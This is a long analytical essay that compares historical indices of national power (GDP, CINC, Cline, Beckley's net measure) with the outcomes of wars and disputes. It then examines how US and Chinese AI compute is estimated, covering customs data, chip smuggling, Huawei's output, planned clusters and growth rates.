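American spending on a war is a rough guide to how much the country was willing to commit to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) puts the cost of the Second World War at 35.8 per cent of American GDP in 1945, the peak year. Korea cost 4.2 per cent in its peak year, 1952, and Vietnam 2.3 per cent in 1968. At constant prices Vietnam cost more than twice as much as Korea, but over a much longer period and out of a larger economy. In both 1952 and 1968, the war itself accounted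 for less than a third of defence spending. Much of the rest went on nuclear weapons and on forces in Europe and elsewhere, whose main purpose was to deter the Soviet Union.

North Vietnam wanted to unite its own country under its own rule, while the United States wanted to save a distant ally and show other allies that it kept its promises. About 58,000 Americans and probably around a million communist soldiers died, yet North Vietnam outlasted the United States. It could win without destroying the American army by fighting until American voters wanted their soldiers home. The last American combat troops left in 1973, Congress cut aid to South Vietnam, and the South fell in 1975.

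The American government also chose not to invade North Vietnam, though it bombed the country heavily. It held back partly because it feared that China would send its army, as it had in Korea. North Vietnam had more to fight with than its own output could provide, because the Soviet Union and China supplied most of its heavy weapons. Even after allowing for that aid, the United States had far more to spend.

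Vietnam may be consistent with Beckley's finding about income, though the Wilson Quarterly calls it the most obvious counterexample and Beckley treats it as an exception that supports the rule. Beckley's data are about battles, and American forces won most of the large battles in Vietnam year after year without making North Vietnam give up.

The Korean War ended in a draw, although China had a tiny industrial base and had barely finished its own civil war. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. An American-led force drove the invaders back and advanced towards the Chinese border, and that winter hundreds of thousands of Chinese troops pushed it out of the North. By mid-1951 the front had settled close to the original border, where it stayed until the armistice of 1953. General Douglas MacArthur wanted to attack China itself, but President Harry Truman refused because a wider war might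 have brought in the Soviet Union and would have taken forces away from Europe.

Whether the Korean War counts as an American failure depends on which aim you judge it by. The United States went to war to save South Korea, and it succeeded. In the autumn of 1950 it adopted the larger aim of uniting Korea, and it failed at that because it wasn't willing to do what uniting the country would have required.

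### What American output could not buy

In 1950 the United States made 3.5 times as much steel as the Soviet Union and generated more than three times as much electricity. A similar lead had helped defeat Germany and Japan in a long war. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by the late 1960s it had enough missiles to destroy American cities even after a surprise attack on its own forces. From then on the United States could not use its larger economy to force a Soviet surrender. Even if it had built thousands more missiles, enough Soviet warheads would have survived to retaliate.

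Nuclear weapons don't explain every case in which the United States didn't use its lead. Between 1945 and 1949 it was the only country with the bomb, but it didn't force the large Soviet army already in Eastern Europe to leave, partly because of that army's size and partly because Americans wanted their soldiers home.

Output still mattered after both countries had nuclear weapons. A stronger economy could not have won a nuclear war, but the two countries also competed for decades in research, conventional weapons and support for their allies. This was expensive, and the country with the stronger economy eventually won. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the nuclear balance hardly changed in the late 1980s, so it cannot explain the timing of the Soviet retreat. They do think it made the retreat easier to accept, because the Soviet Union could cut its army and still be safe from invasion.

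### Were analysts counting the wrong things?

One could say that most of these cases show only that analysts measured resources badly. By 1985 the United States led in computers and in total output, and Japan led China in steel and in income per head, so in both cases the side with more of the right resources came out ahead. Tellis (2000) raises a similar concern in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*. Because some overall indicators rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers, Tellis asks whether the usual measures had gone out of date.

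The reply works well for the Soviet Union, since better figures would have changed what people expected of it in 1985. But it can explain any result, because after a war one can nearly always find something the winner had more of. It can be tested only if somebody chooses the measure before knowing who won. No sensible measure of resources would put North Vietnam ahead of the United States, so better figures would not have predicted the fall of Saigon.

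### How far the same failures could happen with compute

Steel was a good guide to military strength in 1943 but a poor one in 1985, and compute could become misleading in the same way. A country might build up an enormous stock of chips just as something else becomes scarcer and more important. But the Soviet record also supports the view that compute is a good measure, because the country lacked computing by the 1980s. Which view is right depends on whether extra chips still add much to what a country can do, or whether it is already short of something else, such as electricity or engineers.

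A national total of AI chips could also overstate useful capacity, as Soviet statistics did by counting goods that nobody could use. The total can include thousands of chips that have no power supply. Converting it into H100-equivalents adjusts for slow chips but not for idle ones, or for chips doing work that brings the state no advantage.

AI compute has no close equivalent to the food crisis that broke tsarist Russia. Chips need electricity, cooling and eventual replacement, but a government can move a data centre from advertising to weapons research without causing a food shortage. The obstacles are legal and political, because private companies own most of the machines. These obstacles are much smaller than the ones the tsar's officials faced.

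A state with more compute could lose for lack of resolve as easily as one with more steel did. More chips won't make a state care more about a distant ally than its rival cares about its own borders. AI might weaken this limit if machines replaced soldiers. American deaths did much to turn voters against the war in Vietnam, and a government that lost fewer people might hold out longer. But fewer deaths would not give it a stronger reason to fight, and the other side might also have machines.

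Nuclear weapons would limit what a lead in compute could achieve between the United States, China and Russia, unless AI helped one side find or disable the other's weapons. A country with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf would not have this protection. Between nuclear powers, a lead in compute is more likely to matter as the American economic lead did in the 1980s, in a long competition that one side can eventually no longer afford.

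## Indices of national power and how well they predict outcomes

Since the 1950s political scientists have tried to measure power before the outcome is known by combining several resources into one score per country. If such a score works, the country with the higher one should usually win. So far these scores have predicted outcomes better than chance, but less well than their confident use would suggest.

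### How CINC is built

The score researchers use most is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The latest version, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the world's states from 1816 to 2022 and draws on six quantities: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each quantity, the project divides a state's figure by the world total. CINC is the plain average of the six shares:

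CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

A state with a tenth of the world's total in each of the index's six components scores 0.10, and all states' scores add up to 1. China makes about half the world's steel, which alone adds roughly 0.08 to its score.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) uses only six measures, so one wrong figure can distort a state's score considerably. A data-entry error once put Russia's military personnel in 2000 at 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11. A state's score also falls when a new state enters the count, even if nothing about the first state has changed. For example, if a state has 10 units of a world total of 100 and a new state adds 25, the first state's share drops from 10 to 8 per cent. For this reason Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, warn against using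 CINC for comparisons over long periods, in which many states appear or vanish.

They also find CINC's rankings hard to believe. According to the index, China overtook the United States in 1995 and now has roughly twice its power. They say CINC also grossly exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990 because Moscow gave its armed forces enormous resources. Soviet steel production, nearly twice the American tonnage in 1985, must also have raised the score.

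Critics often call the equal weights arbitrary, and no theory explains why urban population should have the same weight as military spending. Fisunoglu and colleagues repeat the usual defence from earlier work, that changing the weights makes no meaningful difference. This does little to justify the weights. Most of the six quantities tend to be large in any populous country, so shifting weight from one to another leaves such a country near the top. Adding nuclear weapons as a seventh component apparently also changes the results only marginally. Nuclear weapons did more than anything else to limit what the United States could force on the Soviet Union, so an index that barely changes when they are added is probably missing something important.

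### Cline's formula and its relatives

Some indices multiply components, whereas CINC adds them. Tellis describes a 1960 index by Clifford German that adds up land, population, industry and military size, then multiplies the total by a score for nuclear capability. Wilhelm Fucks proposed nine formulas in 1965, one of which multiplies the square of a country's population by its energy production. It is unclear why population should be squared, and Fucks's other formulas use different powers.

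The best known of these indices is Ray Cline's, which Tellis gives as

perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline's index of national power added scores for critical mass (population and territory), economic capacity and military capacity, then multiplied the total by the sum of scores for national strategy and national will. A country that Cline thought had half its rival's strategy and will therefore needed twice the material strength to match it. This made much of the score one person's opinion of how determined and well led each country was. The 1977 index ranked the Soviet Union well above the United States, fourteen years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The US Army nonetheless used variants of the formula for its own long-range estimates.

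Cline tried to include leadership and national unity, but Tellis found that most of the older indices simply added up a country's resources, mainly the bulk goods of the industrial age. A review that Tellis cites found that most of these indices rank countries in a similar order. This is weak evidence that the rankings are right, because the indices share many components.

### Beckley's net measure

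In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues that GDP and CINC are both flawed because they are gross measures, which count everything a country produces or owns without subtracting what it must spend before it can use any of that against a rival. Beckley groups these expenses into production costs (the inputs a country uses up and the waste it creates), welfare costs (feeding, housing and caring for its people) and security costs (keeping order at home and guarding its borders). A poor country with a billion people may have enormous output but very little left over to use against a rival.

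Nobody has good records of these costs going back two centuries, so Beckley uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP stands for the country's size, and GDP per head stands for how efficiently it uses its resources. The idea of combining the two comes from the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

Suppose state A has a GDP of 100 and 100 people, and state B has a GDP of 80 and 20 people.

| | State A | State B |
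|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 80 |
| Population | 100 | 20 |
| GDP per head | 1 | 4 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 100 | 320 |
| Share of the two states' combined GDP | 56% | 44% |
| Share of their combined net score | 24% | 76% |

A has the larger economy, but B holds about 76 per cent of the combined net score. Britain and India were a real pair like this in 1850, when Britain's GDP was about half of India's but its income per head was about four times as high. India was about twice as strong as Britain if strength is measured by GDP alone, but multiplying GDP by income per head reverses that ratio, which is much closer to what had happened between them.

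The proxy multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which equals GDP squared divided by population, so any difference in how GDP is measured is squared too. Economists often adjust GDP for the lower prices of goods and services in poorer countries (an adjustment known as purchasing power parity, or PPP). If this adjustment doubled China's GDP, it would quadruple China's net score. The formula doesn't specify whether to make the adjustment, yet the choice greatly affects any comparison of China with the United States.

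The formula also doesn't deduct anything. In 2020 Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed a rival measure, surplus domestic product, which subtracts about $3 a day per inhabitant from a country's GDP as a rough cost of keeping people alive. If subsistence costs 0.5 per person in the example above, A has 50 left over and B has 70. B still leads, but with 58 per cent of the total rather than 76. If subsistence costs less than 0.25 per person, A is ahead.

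Fisunoglu and colleagues compared the great powers since 1980 and found that surplus domestic product ranked them much as GDP did, though India grew somewhat more slowly by the surplus measure. They also doubt the measure's assumption that poor societies can't mobilise their people effectively. North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam but won the war, although Soviet and Chinese weapons complicate the example. The objection is also a fair one to Beckley's proxy.

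### Did the stronger side win?

Beckley tested GDP, CINC and the net proxy against two sets of contests from the past two centuries. One contains 54 wars with a single state on each side, which avoids the problem of how to combine allies' scores. The other contains 276 militarised disputes, in which a state threatened, displayed or used force without a full war. The table shows how often the side with the higher score won.

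| Measure | 54 bilateral wars | 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |
| Coin toss (expected) | 50% | 50% |

Tossing a coin would pick the winner in 27 of the 54 wars on average, and in between 20 and 34 of them about 95 per cent of the time. The side with the larger GDP won about 37, so all three measures did better than chance. But even by the best measure, the weaker side won more than a fifth of the wars and almost a third of the disputes.

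The difference between the measures is less certain. The gap between 70 and 78 per cent comes to only four wars. If CINC and the net proxy picked different winners in just those four, and neither measure was better, the net proxy would still be right in all four one time in sixteen. If they disagreed about more wars, the gap would be even weaker evidence that the net proxy is better. The gap in the disputes is about 17 cases, which is stronger evidence, but the same pairs of rivals tend to recur in such data, so the 276 cases carry less information than 276 unrelated ones would.

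Beckley also reran 24 published studies from leading journals, replacing their measure of power with the net proxy. The statistical model then fitted the data better in most of them. This helps researchers choose a control variable, but fitting existing data is easier than predicting an outcome in advance.

Other tests don't all agree with Beckley's. Tellis cites a 1983 study in which the side with the stronger military on the eve of war won less than half the time. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that the side with greater military capabilities was more likely to win, whether or not it was also richer or more democratic, and that wealth helped too. Their finding is evidence against concluding from Beckley's net measure that wealth is enough, but it doesn't refute Beckley, whose proxy rewards size as well as wealth. The 1983 result is harder to reconcile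 with the other two. It may be partly due to counting only the forces that existed on the first day, a measure by which Germany, for example, was ahead in 1940 but lost the war.

### Wars are not a random sample

All of these tests look at contests that took place, and governments don't choose their contests at random. A state that expects to lose badly has good reason to give way before fighting starts. The wars that remain therefore include an unusual number in which the two sides looked evenly matched, or in which the weaker side cared so much more about the outcome that it fought anyway. Because of this selection effect, 70 per cent is probably an underestimate of how often the stronger state gets its way, as it excludes the cases in which that state got its way without fighting.

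*The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, examines pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. In one analysis, pairs with a large gap in CINC are less likely to get into an armed confrontation. In another, the country with the higher CINC is more likely to start one. These results can both be true, although the chapter presents them as contradictory, if lopsided pairs seldom fight but the stronger country usually starts the fights that do occur. The first result fits the idea that weak states tend to back down. However, both effects are so small that the CINC ratio is almost no help in predicting whether a particular pair will fight.

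Selection also makes it harder to compare measures. Leaders can look up GDP before deciding whether to fight, so a government that goes to war with the smaller economy presumably believes it has some compensating advantage, and sometimes it is right. A measure that both governments consulted will therefore predict the outcomes of wars less well than an equally important one they overlooked. This could account for part of the net proxy's lead, but there is currently no good way to tell how much.

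### Weapons, weights learned from the past, and taxes

Several researchers have tried to improve on CINC without following Beckley. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, objects that the common measures describe latent power, meaning what a country could turn into military strength, and include major weapons only indirectly. Souva's alternative covers 1865 to 2019 and counts mainly armaments: ships, aircraft, land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. These bear more directly on fighting than steel production, which is one of CINC's components. But the measure covers only what a country has already built, so it would have made the United States in 1939 look much weaker than it turned out to be by 1943.

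In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the usual capability ratio, which compares two countries' CINC scores, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. They then trained machine-learning models on past disputes, using the six components of CINC separately instead of averaging them, so that the models could find whatever combinations went with winning. Their resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score improves on guessing by about ten times as much as the ratio does, though this may still be a modest gain because the ratio improves on guessing so little.

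Carroll and Kenkel's verdict on the capability ratio looks harsher than Beckley's 64 per cent for CINC, partly because most militarised disputes end with neither side winning. Carroll and Kenkel predict those stalemates too, while Beckley tests only whether CINC predicts which side won. Knowing which country is stronger may help predict the winner if there is one, without helping predict whether there will be one.

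A learned score also differs from an index because it gives the chance that one country would beat another, so it provides no national total for ranking countries. It has to learn from past disputes, which makes it poorly suited to a new resource such as AI compute, for which there is hardly any history of winners and losers.

Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer a third approach, which multiplies GDP by a score for political capacity running from 0 to 1. Governments differ in how much of their economy they can mobilise, and tax collection is a convenient indicator of this. The score compares the tax a government collects with the most that a country of its type could collect, and adjusts for life expectancy. It is only moderately correlated with income per head (0.43), which supports the view that some poor states are good at mobilising what they have. The reason for including life expectancy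 is less clear, since a long-lived population is not obviously easier to mobilise. The researchers judge their measure the most accurate because its curves match what scholars believe about the past forty years. They don't test it against the results of wars or disputes, so their claim rests on expert opinion, which an index is supposed to check.

These measures disagree most about the contest that interests governments now.

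| Measure | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC | Ahead since 1995 |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | Ahead since about 2015 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | Still behind in 2021 |
| GDP × political capacity | Close to level around 2019 |
| GDP × GDP per head | Well behind |

The first four rows come from Fisunoglu and colleagues and the last from Beckley. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that the rival measures are strongly correlated and that the choice between them rarely changes a study's results much. That holds for a data set of nearly two hundred countries, because any sensible measure ranks the United States above Luxembourg. It doesn't help someone choose a measure for comparing two very large powers when one is much richer per person and the other much more populous.

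### Power to do what?

David Baldwin would say that the search for a better overall index is a mistake. If power depends on who is trying to get whom to do what, no ranking of countries can be right for every dispute, and we should expect a low success rate from an index that ignores what the dispute is about. Tellis takes this argument seriously but worries that, pushed far enough, it makes every case unique and rules out comparison. As a compromise, Tellis describes using a few separate measures for broad areas such as security, the economy and the environment.

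Tellis's framework is meant for studying a few major powers one at a time. It covers a country's resources, how well its government and society convert them, and the military capability that results. It deliberately offers no formula for computing a score, and it doesn't address whether a powerful country will get its way in any particular dispute. This may have been sensible for its intended readers, who were intelligence analysts trying to spot a future rival of the United States. But because the framework makes no predictions about outcomes, it can't be tested against them.

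The historian Phillips O'Brien makes a related complaint in *War and Power* (2025). He thinks analysts misjudge wars because they sort countries into great powers and the rest, and look at the forces each has at the start instead of how well a society can run and replace those forces as the war goes on. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this complaint well. Russia was far ahead by GDP, CINC and Beckley's proxy, but it failed to take Kyiv. Ukraine also received weapons and money from much richer countries, which none of these national scores includes.

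### Four questions for a compute index

A country's total of AI chips, in H100-equivalents or any other unit, is a single-variable index of power, like those earlier analysts made from steel, energy or warships. It is worth testing on the questions where those indices did badly.

A chip total measures an input, as a steel total did. It could still be useful, since GDP is not an outcome either and the side with more of it won about two thirds of the time. But the more steps there are between an input and what a state wants, the more chances there are for a lead to disappear. An index could instead count something closer to the outcome, such as the amount of AI work a country's government and firms get done, much as Souva counts weapons. That figure would be harder to collect, and would be a poorer measure of what the country could do if it had to.

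Surplus domestic product subtracts the cost of keeping people alive from a country's output. An equivalent measure for compute would subtract chips that have no electricity and capacity that the country cannot easily spare from its ordinary business. Analysts would have to decide which uses are too important to interrupt. Bank fraud detection would probably count, but video recommendations could presumably stop in an emergency.

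Beckley's proxy predicts outcomes better than GDP because it multiplies a country's size by a rough indicator of how efficiently the country uses its resources. A compute index could similarly multiply the number of chips by the useful work each one does, but that work is hard to measure independently of the results the index is meant to predict. If an analyst infers that a country uses its chips more efficiently because it has better models, the index will match the results whatever they are. Cline's scores for national will were open to the same abuse.

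CINC and GDP can be tested against two centuries of wars, but estimates of national AI compute go back only a few years, and so far compute has not clearly decided any major war or crisis. Peaceful contests might provide a test sooner, such as which country's AI services third countries buy, or which side gives way in a dispute over export controls. Researchers should publish the compute scores and choose the contests before the outcomes are known, and should include disputes that end without a winner. Because the United States leads in compute and also has the largest economy at market exchange rates, a compute index is worth using only if it predicts the winner more often than GDP does, not just more often than chance.

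## Counting the compute a country has

Nobody has a full count of the AI chips in any country, so every national total is an estimate. Analysts estimate that the United States has about three, five, seven or fourteen times as much AI compute as China, depending on what they count.

### Sales, customs records and known sites

One way to count chips is to divide sales revenue by price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does this using the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from AI hardware and the estimated prices of its chips. It then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. The world total is fairly reliable, because listed companies have to report their revenue. But knowing who paid for a chip isn't enough to determine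 which country it went to.

Customs records are better for showing where compute is. The latest result, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, is that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is roughly the seven-to-one ratio that Dan Wang cites. Customs records don't always match, though. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

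Analysts can also count individual clusters (groups of chips that work together) using news reports and company statements. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that the American share was about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share 15 per cent. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which describes the data, estimates that they cover only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound. China's true share may still have been 15 per cent or less, because the data also miss most American clusters, and the later customs figure is lower.

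Finally, the CSIS paper by Barath Harithas forecast 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. (The paper's own breakdown gives China 4.8 million in its heading, but the items add up to 4.6 million.)

| What the analysts counted | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, forecast for end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
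| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% | 14 to 1 |

The first ratio is the smallest mainly because Harithas counts weak and strong chips equally. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and B20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, with a combined performance of only about 220,000 H100s. Harithas knew that the raw count understated the American lead.

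A country's share of compute can also depend on the unit, even when everyone agrees on which chips it has. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of world compute at about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts. The shares differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

H100-equivalents are the better unit, though they usually rest on a chip's rated calculations per second, which is a theoretical maximum. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about three quarters of the H100's speed, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that tests by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek put it closer to 60 per cent. Ratings also ignore memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's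 capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6 times. If American companies own most of the newest chips, as seems likely, H100-equivalents probably understate their lead in running AI agents.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

The largest ratio in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by the company that owns them, wherever the data centres are. The American figure covers only the five largest American owners, which understates the gap in ownership. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

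The location and ownership of compute differ most outside the two big powers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries other than the United States. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of total investment value, which the study used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56 per cent. Projects run by domestic companies made up 11 per cent of total value, and the study could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent. American companies therefore ran about three quarters of the projects with a known operator, measured by value.

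The paper also says that foreign companies ran about 53 per cent of the value. That figure seems to include Chinese companies operating inside China, which account for about four percentage points, so the real foreign share is probably nearer 49 per cent.

An operator's nationality matters because a government can claim legal authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. Richardson and colleagues start from an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, and add the American-run 48 per cent of the rest:

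0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, American law could reach about 76 per cent of world capacity. The figure is very rough because it mixes ordinary data centres with AI ones and finished projects with planned ones. It also measures a legal claim, and the researchers stress that actual control depends on whether the company cooperates, what treaties exist and how far the government can enforce its rules. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same point about the AI industry as a whole, that neither ownership nor location proves a government is in control. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, but only one of these activities is in Switzerland. In Vietnam, local firms hold one position and the country hosts four.

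The company using the chips may not own them or be based in the country where they are located. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. A count by location would credit those chips to Malaysia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore describes a separate estimate of the compute each leading developer uses. The separate estimate is also necessary for American companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute.

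Some Chinese firms have also obtained their own chips abroad. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, an industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies outside China. These chips would not count towards China's 10 per cent share by location or its 5 per cent share by ownership, since the ownership figure covers only buyers in mainland China. In November 2026 the US issued a rule against Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely, so rented compute may become less important.

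American compute also helps Chinese developers in a way that the rule doesn't cover. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick and two co-authors (2026) found at least 16 providers based outside China offering DeepSeek's latest model. Many such companies run Chinese models on American chips in American-owned data centres. This compute is American by location, ownership and legal reach, but some of its output spreads Chinese technology and earns money for Chinese firms.

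### Smuggled chips

China's total depends heavily on how many chips smugglers have brought in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases that remain allegations, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied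 the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each probably handles, which gave 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling gets discovered. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The same known cases would imply a total eight times larger if 10 per cent of smuggling were discovered than if 80 per cent were. The two calculations agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because some of the same chips appear in both. The agreement between Epoch AI's estimate and a lower one of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk is not independent confirmation either, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security.

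Some estimates appear to disagree only because they use different units. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's own figure is 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips are more powerful than an H100.

Smuggling explains much of the gap between China's share by ownership and its share by location. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips gives nearly 1.9 million, or between 8 and 9 per cent of a world total of about 22 million. Rounding and the later date of the customs figure could explain the remaining difference from 10 per cent. At the top of the range for smuggling, China would have about 2.8 million, still far behind the United States.

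Chips can also be close to China without being in use there. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. It belongs in China's total if the total is meant to cover compute China could use soon, but not if it covers only what China is using now.

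### Huawei's output

China's own chip production is still small. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC, which manufactures for Huawei, worked properly, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China, as TSMC in Taiwan is thought to have made more than 2 million Ascend processor parts for companies secretly acting for Huawei.

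Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei still passed Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI compute in China, because official Nvidia sales there had largely stopped. These figures suggest that China can't hold even a tenth of the world's compute by relying on its own factories, and that its share will fall unless it can import, smuggle or rent more.

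### Planned clusters

Some rankings put the United Arab Emirates second in the world in AI compute, ahead of China, which is possible only if they count planned data centres as finished. Epoch AI's cluster data, which mark planned sites as such, include two in Abu Dhabi totalling about 22.5 million H100-equivalents, others in Saudi Arabia totalling about 7 million, and one in South Korea with about 5 million. The whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

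Most of the Emirati total is one entry of 20 million for the second phase, planned for 2030, of a five-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI calls this a very rough estimate based on the stated power capacity and completion year. The other entry, 2.5 million, is part of the same campus, so some chips may be counted twice.

Even if the campus opens on time, the ranking compares chips from 2030 with today's stock. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2031, of which the campus would have a little over 1 per cent. China also looks smaller in such rankings because its plans are mostly secret, which is why the Federal Reserve's staff left it out of their chart of planned clusters. Other plans may fail. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious trouble in 12 per cent of the projects they studied.

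### How fast the stock grows and ages

The world's compute is growing so fast that old plans and totals are badly misleading. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's newer figure, from October 2026, is for the compute added each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually do so too.

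With a constant growth rate, a lead in compute can be expressed as a length of time:

months = 12 × ln(lead) ÷ ln(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | A 7 to 1 lead in months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 7 months | 20 |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 25 |
| 2.2 times | 11 months | 30 |
| 1.25 times | 37 months | 105 |

The last two rates, for the present and for 2031, come from Europe 2031. They measure growth in gigawatts, so computing power will grow somewhat faster than these rates. The slowdown matters because a 7 to 1 lead equals less than two years of growth at the fastest rate in the table and almost nine years at the slowest.

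A lead of 25 months is the time a country whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would need to reach its rival's present level. If both countries' compute grew at that rate, the rival would still have seven times as much at the end of the 25 months. If China's compute grew 3.3-fold a year and that of the United States 2.5-fold, China would need about seven years to catch up. The American lead in compute is several times as long as the six to nine months that Wang gives for the lead in models.

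Steel production changed much more slowly. The United States made a little over three times as much steel as the Soviet Union in 1950, and the Soviet Union needed about twenty years to catch up. Mills lasted for decades, and the Soviet Union still relied on its old open-hearth furnaces in 1985.

Chips go out of date quickly. The H100, which gives the unit its name, brought in less than 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. Old chips still work, but they soon become a small part of the total. If the world's compute grows 2.5 times a year, 60 per cent of it is always less than a year old. A country with 10 per cent of the total that stopped adding chips would have 4 per cent after one year and less than 2 per cent after two.

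A lead in chips today is less secure than a lead in steel mills was, and access to future chips matters more. If Europe 2031's forecast is right, the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026 had about 8 per cent of the capacity the world will have in 2031.

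## Getting chips powered and running

A chip counted in a national total may still be months or years from being used. It needs a building, electricity, cooling, fast links to other chips, and software that runs on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the capital cost of an AI data centre. But a problem with the other 20 per cent can hold up the whole project.

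### Sites, permits and power

A developer first needs land, planning permission and a source of power. The chips usually arrive last, so a delay in getting any of these mostly postpones their delivery. If companies commit to fixed delivery dates years ahead, however, chips may pile up in warehouses.

Getting power is usually the longest wait. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. A site needs roughly 1.3 watts for every watt that reaches its computers, largely because of cooling. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors collected reported waiting times for a grid connection, which are one to three years in the United States as a whole, up to seven in Northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain, and as long as ten in the Netherlands. Large transformers, which change the voltage between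 long-distance lines and users, take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five, up from one before the pandemic.

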